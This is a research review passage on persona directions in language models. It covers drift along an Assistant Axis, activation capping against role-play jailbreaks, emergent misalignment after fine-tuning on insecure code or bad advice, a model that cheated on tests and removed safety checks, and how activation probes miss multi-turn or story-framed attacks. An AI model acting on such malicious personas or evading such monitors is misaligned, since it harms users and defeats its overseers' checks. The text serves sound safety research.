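Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps, and 17 of the models had a gap of at least 0.30. The table shows how soon the gap appeared in four Anthropic models.

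| Model | Step 1 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

In the three models that changed, most of the gap had appeared by step 25. When Claude Sonnet 5 was tested across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced about the same effect as the real history. This looks more like a quick response to being in the middle of real work than a gradual drift.

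The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on which model does the scoring. The average gap over the 57 sessions was 0.17 with the main judge but −0.12 with another, and combining two judges' scores gave a gap indistinguishable from zero. The ranking of the models was more stable. In tests of newer models from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and almost zero for GPT-6.

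These results are consistent with the finding that coding keeps models near the Assistant end. Lu and colleagues measured models' positions while they answered coding questions, but Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about something personal. If the latest message largely determines a model's position, the two kinds of question should give different results.

Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back along the axis at layer 32 after a coding session. The projection returned towards its normal value, but the answers did not become more Assistant-like, and their score fell by 0.24. The researchers tried only one layer and three steering strengths, and they did not check whether the text stayed fluent. Still, the result shows that a normal projection doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. A short reminder in the conversation worked much better, raising the scores of nearly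 all models almost to the maximum. However, the reminder stated that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is close to the answer that the scoring rewards.

### Position on the axis and harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant predicts harmful answers. They created 2,750 opening exchanges by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, then tried 440 different harmful requests after each one. The absolute correlation between the projection in the first exchange and the rate of harmful answers in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so the projection accounts for 15 to 27% of the variance in that rate. It would predict a single answer less well, because averaging over 440 requests removes much of the randomness.

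Models near the Assistant end of the axis rarely gave harmful answers, while those far from it sometimes did. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complies with harmful requests much more often. An alarm based on the axis would flag both, and its errors would mostly be false alarms. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible, which is a weaker claim than saying it produces them.

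### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant might damage a model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed *activation capping*, which changes the state only when the projection is too low:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

where *h* is the state, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of *v* and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

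Despite its name, this operation sets a floor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which applies similar methods to models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored, gives each of the three operations below its own name. The table shows what each does to a projection of 2 and one of 7.

| Operation | 2 becomes | 7 becomes |
|---|---|---|
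| Addition of 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Cap at 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Floor at 5 | 5 | 7 |

The best settings reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives a figure of roughly 50%. Given the original success rates, about a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks would still work. The researchers chose the settings by their results on these same evaluations, so the reduction might be smaller on new jailbreaks.

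Capping also helped outside jailbreaks, in several simulated conversations that had gone badly, though these are individual examples. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening its consciousness, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen was more cautious and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

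The intervention probably also changes many ordinary answers. Lu and colleagues set the floor close to the average projection of default answers. If default answers are spread evenly around that average, about half fall below the floor, although most of those would need only a small correction.

### One direction in many layers

Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. The best settings used 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama, with a separate version of the axis for each layer. Steering at one middle layer did change behaviour, but it shifted every token by a fixed amount, regardless of its projection onto the axis. Capping only raises unusually low projections to a typical value, so its changes are closer in size to those that occur naturally.

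This suggests that no single layer holds the persona. If one did, restoring a normal value there should be enough. More likely, later layers recompute the persona from the rest of the state, or attention retrieves it again from earlier text. The toy gate has similar redundancy, with several copies of the mode. The axis is still compact in that capping adjusts at most 8 or 16 numbers per token. Immersion is also spread across at least two SAE features. Steering with both had a stronger effect than steering with either alone, and *Many Are My Names* doesn't claim that they are the only ones involved.

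### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues studied the axis only in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the method in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so the direction doesn't depend on the full list of roles.

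The axes for the other 30 languages were less similar to the English one, with similarities from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Chance variation can't explain the Swahili result, because two separate estimates of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. Similarity to the English axis tended to rise with a language's share of web pages, although Chinese reached only 0.621 despite its large share. Part of the pattern could come from weaker role-playing or worse translations in less common languages. Qwen was fully in character in 82% of answers in the most common languages, but in only 38% in the least common. Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern when they used all the answers, but no native speakers checked the machine translations.

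The differences matter most for the threshold. In all 30 other languages, the model's average projection on the English axis was below the English floor even when it answered normally. Capping at that floor would therefore change its default behaviour in all of them, and a monitor using the same threshold would raise false alarms.

The differences mattered less for steering. Yoo and colleagues tested a jailbreak, in nine languages, that asks the model to play an amoral character. Steering towards the Assistant end cut clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%. When they steered away from it, using a language's own axis gave a harmful rate only 2.1 percentage points higher than using the English one. The English axis can therefore control behaviour in other languages, but its readings need a separate scale for each language.

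### Vectors for single traits

A *persona vector* represents one trait, such as malice or flattery, instead of the distance from the Assistant. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, and Lu and colleagues built on it. For each trait,

persona vector = (average state in answers that show the trait) − (average state in answers that don't)

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper that reviews this research, lists seven traits from Chen and colleagues' work: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. A vector for evil should be able to separate the angel persona from the demon persona, which the Assistant Axis can't do.

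Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to monitor changes in a model's character, including those caused by fine-tuning. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tests whether the vectors can also detect a trait requested in a system prompt. For each trait, the study used 25 prompts, each written to request the trait at one of five levels. The vector scores rose roughly in line with the requested level for every trait. This supports using persona vectors to check a prompt before a conversation starts, but the study compared the scores with the requested levels, not with the model's later behaviour.

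Some traits are much easier to steer than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and rated the answers from 0 to 100. They call a trait *natural* if it scores at least 70 without steering and steering adds no more than 10 points, and *steerable* if it scores below 70 without steering and steering adds at least 10. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable and 24 natural. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable and 29 natural. Traits that help with completing tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models.

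Zeng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that steering acts on departures from a model's defaults and not on the defaults themselves. But they only tried to increase each trait, and a trait that already scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points. Subtracting the vectors would show whether these traits are hard to change.

Building a persona vector can also fail for the traits that matter most. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for examples of evil answers, it refused, so they had no such answers to average. They instead took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model. A developer who wants to monitor a well-trained model for malice may face the same obstacle.

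Beckmann and Butlin argue that persona vectors are *gateway features*, which gate a model's existing knowledge and behaviour by determining which parts come into play. They argue this partly because steering with persona vectors works best in the central layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as would be expected if the persona were already set by then. But steering of a fixed strength may be too weak in late layers, a caveat that also applies to Liu and colleagues' language direction. Moreover, capping the Assistant Axis worked best in layers about 70 to 90% of the way through the model.

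Work by Gilg and colleagues, which Beckmann and Butlin describe, gives a more direct sign of gating. They found a direction that indicates how much a model favours a task. With the default Assistant, the value along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. With an evil persona, it is high for the phishing email. The same request therefore has a different effect inside the model depending on the persona, as in the toy gate. To show that a persona vector is the gate, researchers would have to change that vector alone and check whether the preference reverses.

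## The misaligned persona that fine-tuning can bring out

A developer can also accidentally change a model's default character through training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The leading explanation is that the training strengthens features the model had already learned for malicious characters. These features control the misalignment, but each seems to control only part of it.

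### How a narrow fault could spread

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

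The fault in the training data seems to matter less than what the data implies about its author. When Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users who requested it for teaching, the malicious answers largely disappeared. Someone who writes insecure code for a security course may be decent, while someone who slips it in unasked is careless or hostile.

A persona switch would explain why the effect is so broad. Suppose a feature *p* makes the model more likely to say whatever a malicious character would say. Raising *p* makes bad car advice more likely, so training on bad car advice will tend to raise *p*. But *p* also affects answers about money, politics and everything else. To avoid this, the model would have to learn to give bad advice only about cars. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), a study of models trained against their own beliefs, cites an argument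 that the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one.

Reinforcement learning gives some support for this account. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number, which carries little information about how a malicious character talks, so the model had probably learned this before this training.

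### Ten features out of 2.1 million

To find the features responsible, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. It had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any one token.
2. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they subtracted the average activation before fine-tuning from the average after it, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
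3. They steered the original model with each of these features, at 0.4 times the typical size of the model's state, and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten features with the strongest effect.

A separate model scored the answers and counted them as misaligned if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

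Each feature's number is its rank by how much its activation rose. The ten that remained range from #10 to #573, so the nine features that rose most are not among them. A large change in activation therefore helps to find candidates, but is a poor guide to which ones control the behaviour.

The strongest was #10, which Wang and colleagues call the *toxic persona* feature. In ordinary text, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured wartime airmen joking about the houses they had fired on. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that give the model a character to play. Its peak activation was higher on a random role-playing jailbreak than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time. Compared with another kind of jailbreak, it was higher 93% of the time.

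Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. When offered one wish, for example, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so the feature passes the control test both when added and when subtracted. However, the push was 0.4 times the state's size, about as large as the one that made Qwen3-4B switch to Chinese, so the same doubt applies about whether the feature has this effect in ordinary use.

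When Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction to the original model, the model became better at predicting all the sets of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost all the sets of correct advice. Raising the feature is therefore a direct way for training on wrong advice to reduce the loss.

### What the other nine features do

Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. One responds to sarcastic bad advice, another to sarcastic remarks by fictional characters, and a third to understatement. They point in more similar directions than random features do, but they are distinct.

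Different features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. Steering with #31, a satire feature, caused factual errors. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to raise the satire features, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to raise the understatement feature. No single feature produced the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

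Training on bad advice also makes some features less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to this work, reports that several of the features whose activity fell most relate to helpful assistants and help keep the model aligned. A misaligned model may therefore have lost some of its usual character as well as gained a malicious one.

### A warning during training

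Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature rose more in every misaligned model they examined than in any aligned one. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because they had chosen the feature partly because of how much it rose in some of those same misaligned models.

Some training sets of 6,000 examples mixed good and bad ones. The table shows the smallest share of bad examples at which each sign of misalignment appeared.

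| Sign of trouble | Insecure code | Wrong health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona feature rises | 5% | 5% |
| Behavioural test finds misalignment | 75% | 25% |

The feature's activation rose with about 300 bad examples, while the behavioural test found nothing until there were 1,500 or 4,500. The warning is "early" in the sense that it appears at a lower share of bad data. Wang and colleagues compared separately trained models, so their result doesn't show how many training steps in advance a monitor could raise an alarm.

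The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. This model scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but on other tests it was more likely than before to deceive and to remove safety checks. Some models trained on text written by people gave malicious answers even though the feature was not very active. Those answers were often close to incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think they had a different cause, but an alarm based on this feature alone would miss them.

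A developer might not know in advance which prompts reveal the problem. When Wang and colleagues used only the training data to rank features by how much their activation rose, the toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A developer could find these features by reading a hundred feature descriptions, but would have to recognise which ones mattered.

The toxic persona feature's rise at 5% may have reflected a real problem, since a model can be misaligned in ways that the usual questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, as in the code data. Even models trained on 5% insecure code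 showed some misalignment under this prompt, although nobody seems to have measured the feature in these models.

### A quick but incomplete cure

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least by the usual test. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, even though the subject was different, and left 0.5% of answers misaligned. The toxic persona feature's activation also fell after training on health advice, but not to its original level.

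Dubiński and colleagues found that further training can also leave a little misalignment hidden. After training on 10,000 harmless chat examples, their insecure-code model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the Python prompt, the rate was about ten times as high, though still only 0.41%. Harmless data therefore reduced misalignment much more when used after the bad data than when mixed in with it, but testing with only the ordinary questions would have made the misalignment seem to be gone.

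### Villains in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with a version trained on correct advice in the same field, so that changes caused by the subject matter would cancel out. From the features that differed most, they picked 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment or safety, and used them to steer the models. The last two columns show the highest share of misaligned answers.

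| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Best single feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

In three of the models, steering with one feature caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did. Random features from the same lists almost never had any effect, so steering in general doesn't explain the results. But only a fifth of the chosen features worked, and as in GPT-4o, how much a feature's activation rose didn't predict how well it steered the model.

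The strongest feature in Gemma 3 responds to attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or uncensored mode, much like the toxic persona feature. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of answer to the same prompt: a demand for worship from the whole world, a set of rules about gender, and a call for a mass movement. Subtracting the features that best caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models. It should have worked in all of them if a single feature controlled misalignment in each model.

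Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models to find out what kind of text might have formed these features. For each of 23 features, they ranked the documents by how strongly they activated it. The top documents often described fictional villains, domination and coercive control. Others shared only a tone, such as mockery. Because the models' training data is not public, these rankings show what sort of text the features respond to but cannot identify the texts that formed them.

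The researchers then trained models on the top documents, which raised the corresponding feature in 21 of 23 cases but did not produce coherent misalignment. They also had a language model write questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% after training on questions and answers based on random documents. Both the villainous content and its presentation as an assistant's reply therefore contribute to the effect. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role instead of creating a new one.

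### One switch or several levers

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the persona exists before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. For each of four fields, Nadaf took the four main directions in which the model's state differed between the prompts. The directions from different fields overlapped far more than chance would predict.

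Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the model's state throughout training, the rate was zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing them during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so it may have blocked learning from the training data in general, and not just the spread of misalignment.

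Removing the directions after training reduced misalignment by only 36%. Other features may cause the rest, or the method may be too weak, and Nadaf leaves both possibilities open. So even several directions together have not been shown to account for most of the misbehaviour in an already misaligned model.

The misalignment direction can also depend on the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned versions of the same model. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, whereas removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%. These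 results would be unlikely if a single direction controlled misalignment in all misaligned models.

Models that fine-tuning has made misaligned don't always describe themselves as misaligned. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B would say they were more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. Those trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although they also often gave harmful answers. This is evidence against a single feature setting the model's whole character, because its behaviour and its description of itself should then change together.

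These results fit better with several features each having a partial effect than with a single feature acting as a switch. The toxic persona feature has the strongest known effect in GPT-4o, but sarcasm features, weakened assistant features and the type of training data also affect the outcome. Even so, the ten features involved are a very small fraction of the 2.1 million. None of these studies directly tests for gating.

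### When the characters themselves break down

In a rival account, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, which they call *persona-model collapse*. They asked four models to play 100 characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. They compared the original models with versions trained on secure code and versions trained on insecure code.

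After training on insecure code, the characters' answers became more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The same character also gave less consistent answers. Costa and Vicente measured this with

*R* = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

and found that *R* fell by an average of 75% after insecure code, which corresponds to four times the spread. But it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. A loss of general ability doesn't explain the results, since scores on a broad test of knowledge showed no clear decline.

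The researchers also looked inside Qwen3-235B, where they measured how many directions the differences between 1,000 characters occupied:

*PR* = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction *i*. If the variance is spread equally over four directions, *PR* is 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 0 and 0, *PR* is 100/82, or about 1.2. In the final layer, *PR* was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original. This drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Moving every character the same distance towards malice would leave *PR* unchanged, so a simple shift can't explain the drop. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point.

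The term "collapse" doesn't fit part of this evidence well. After training on insecure code, the average answers of different characters moved further apart, so the model still distinguished them, though more crudely. Collapse alone also doesn't easily explain why adding one feature to an undamaged model makes it malicious while most of its answers remain coherent, or why about 120 examples can remove nearly all of a model's misalignment.

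Costa and Vicente leave open whether collapse is the whole explanation. They note that the toxic persona feature could reflect a malicious character, a failure to maintain any coherent character, or both. To separate the two, they propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original answers in character. If the Assistant still became malicious, that would show that misalignment doesn't require collapse.

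### Fixed by training or triggered by context

The drift described in the previous section happens within a conversation, and a new conversation starts from the usual character. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new tendency is present from the start of every conversation. The toxic persona feature becomes more active in both situations, after harmful fine-tuning and when an ordinary model is given a persona jailbreak.

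Training doesn't necessarily leave the malicious persona on all the time, however. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the original model:

distance = 1 − cos(*x*, *μ*)

where *x* is the model's state on the prompt and *μ* is its average state on the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When the researchers instead told four original models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

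The correlation for prompted evil varied widely around that average, from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. In the first model, it was about as strong as after fine-tuning. The results also don't rule out a persona that context activates. If training taught the model to activate a malicious feature mainly on prompts like its training data, harm would fall as prompts became less like that data, as observed.

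Dubiński and colleagues found such conditional behaviour after training GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes characters that a model learns in training and that appear in response to particular triggers but not in standard tests.

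Training produces such a persona, and it can appear partway through a conversation. Comparing a model's features before and after training might miss it if none of the test prompts resembles the harmful data. In the fish example, the prompts would have to mention the sea.

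## Using a mode-selecting feature as a monitor

A persona that appears only after certain triggers is hard to find with a fixed set of test prompts. A monitor instead measures the feature in real conversations as the model runs, which takes almost no compute. But most alarms about a rare mode will be false, and the mode is often already clear from the text without a monitor.

### From a projection to an alarm

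A simple monitor for one mode involves six steps:

1. Choose a feature and a layer. This gives a direction *v* of length 1, computed from texts that differ in mode and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
2. Project the model's state at each token *t* onto the direction: *s*ₜ = *h*ₜ · *v*.
3. Average the result over the last *w* tokens.
4. Run the monitor on ordinary traffic and set a threshold that few answers exceed.
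5. Raise an alarm only if the average stays above the threshold for several tokens in a row.
6. Pass the case to a costlier check, such as a second language model or a person who reads the conversation.

In the example below, the window is four tokens long, the threshold is 4, and the alarm requires two high averages in a row.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
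| Projection | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of last four | – | – | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 5 | 6.5 |

The 9 at token 3, which could come from a single foreign name, never lifts the average above 3. The lasting change begins at token 7 and triggers the alarm at token 10. This three-token delay hardly matters for a persona that lasts several paragraphs, but it would make the monitor too slow to act before a language switch, because the feature may rise only one token before the switch.

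The threshold should limit false alarms per answer, because small error rates per token add up. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of triggering at least one. A developer can instead record the highest average in each ordinary answer and choose a threshold that only 1% of those maximums exceed.

A monitor can fail because of how it combines its scores across tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks, but it missed 99% of attacks placed among whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. Averaging over so many tokens diluted the signal. For example,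 if 100 tokens in a million-token prompt score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −1.

Another version kept a running average and took its highest value:

*m*ₜ = 0.5*s*ₜ + 0.5*m*ₜ₋₁

The running-average monitor missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.0% of harmless short ones. A longer prompt gives the running average more chances to reach a high value by accident. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the model's state, and uses the highest of these averages. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts.

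The probe's design affected test error much more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the simple linear probe and the best design was 3.9 points.

### What the monitor costs

A projection takes one multiplication for each dimension of the model's state. In a model with 70 billion parameters and a state size of 8,192, that is 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model itself performs roughly one per parameter:

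8,192 / 70,000,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

Monitoring one direction adds about a ten-millionth to the model's computation. Even monitoring 100 directions in each of 80 layers would add only about 0.1%.

Monitoring SAE features can take far more compute. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs with about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. These SAEs keep only the 32 strongest features per token, but must compute all 131,000 to find them. With a state size of 2,048, this takes about 268 million multiplications per layer, or 4.3 billion over 16 layers, which is several times the work of the model itself. A developer who needs just one feature can avoid most of this by computing only its pre-activation, but the feature can then count as active when the full SAE would have dropped it.

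Storage is a bigger problem than arithmetic in training a probe. At two bytes per number, one state of 8,192 numbers takes 16 kilobytes, and one layer's states for a million-token prompt take 16 gigabytes. A running monitor can discard each state after projecting it, but training needs many of them at once. In the Gemini experiments, training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

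The monitor still uses little compute compared with a language model that reads every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that adding such a model could double the total compute if it is as capable as the model it checks. Most of the resources spent on a feature-based monitor will therefore probably go to following up on its alarms.

### How many alarms are right

Suppose that 0.74% of answers change mode, a rate similar to those for unplanned language switches, and that a monitor catches 90% of these answers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The results for 100,000 answers would be as follows.

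| | Answers | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mode changed | 740 | 666 |
| Mode did not change | 99,260 | 4,963 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,629 |

Only 666 of the 5,629 alarms are right, or about 12%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of answers that change mode, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of the other answers that it flags. When *p* is small, *f* dominates the result. Lowering *f* from 5% to 1% makes 40% of the alarms right, and lowering it to 0.1% makes 87% right. Raising *d* from 90% to 100% at the original *f* would improve the figure only from 12% to 13%.

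A malicious persona might be much rarer than a language switch. If it appeared in one answer in 10,000, the same monitor with a false-alarm rate *f* of 5% would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every 9 correct ones. Even with *f* at 0.1%, only 8% of alarms would be correct.

A second check can make a poor first stage useful. Suppose it confirms 95% of the correct alarms and 2% of the false ones. Of the 5,629 alarms in the table, it would confirm 633 real changes and 99 false alarms, so 86% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The second check reads only 5.6% of the answers, but if it uses a model as large as the monitored one, it still costs nearly half a million times as much as the projections. Halving the first stage's false alarms would therefore save far more money than making the projection faster.

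This calculation assumes that the two stages make different mistakes. If a Thai answer about Chinese poetry triggers the feature for Chinese, a second model might also mistake the quoted lines for an unplanned switch to Chinese. The second stage would then confirm more than 2% of the false alarms.

The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks, because nearly all traffic is harmless. False alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity had the lowest weight, less than half that of a missed attack.

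They also tested a two-stage system that used the probe's result when its score fell below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the remaining cases to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and some settings beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

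### What the text already shows

A monitor that reads the model's internal state is worthwhile only if it works earlier or takes less compute than reading the text, or detects something that the text doesn't show. Such a monitor is hardest to justify for language, because the mode is visible in the output. Andrylie and colleagues used 540 language-specific SAE features to identify which of 15 languages a text was in. For each language, they counted how often its features were active across all tokens and layers, and chose the language with the highest count. The method was about as accurate as fastText, a small text classifier that doesn't need a language model. The SAE method's advantage was that researchers could inspect the features behind each decision.

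Text can also reveal a good deal about changes of persona. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, built a monitor for coding agents whose internal states users can't access. It aims to detect when an agent forgets a user's constraints, repeats mistakes or invents earlier agreements. It reads only the user's messages and compares each one with short descriptions of good and bad working habits:

drift score = (similarity to good habits) − (similarity to bad habits)

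Each similarity is a weighted average over the three closest descriptions. On messages from real sessions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen message labelled as drift scored worse than a randomly chosen normal one 83% of the time. A language model assigned the labels, so this figure measures agreement with that model's judgement.

The result fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the user's latest message largely predicts a model's position on the Assistant Axis. An activation monitor that did no better than such a text method would add little except perhaps speed, since Wang's system takes 1.8 seconds per message on an ordinary processor.

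The Gemini study has the most detailed comparison between an internal probe and a language model that reads text. The table shows the error rates of the selected probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified each prompt by following written instructions.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
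| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe had a slightly higher overall weighted error (2.6% compared with 2.0%) but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. It did well on known jailbreaks but badly on attacks that took several turns or were written as stories, perhaps because recognising those requires more interpretation.

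This comparison shows that probes can be good value, but it doesn't show that the internal state contains information missing from the text. The probe learned from examples labelled by security experts, while Flash had only instructions. Comparing the probe with a small text classifier trained on the same examples would be a fairer test of what the activations add.

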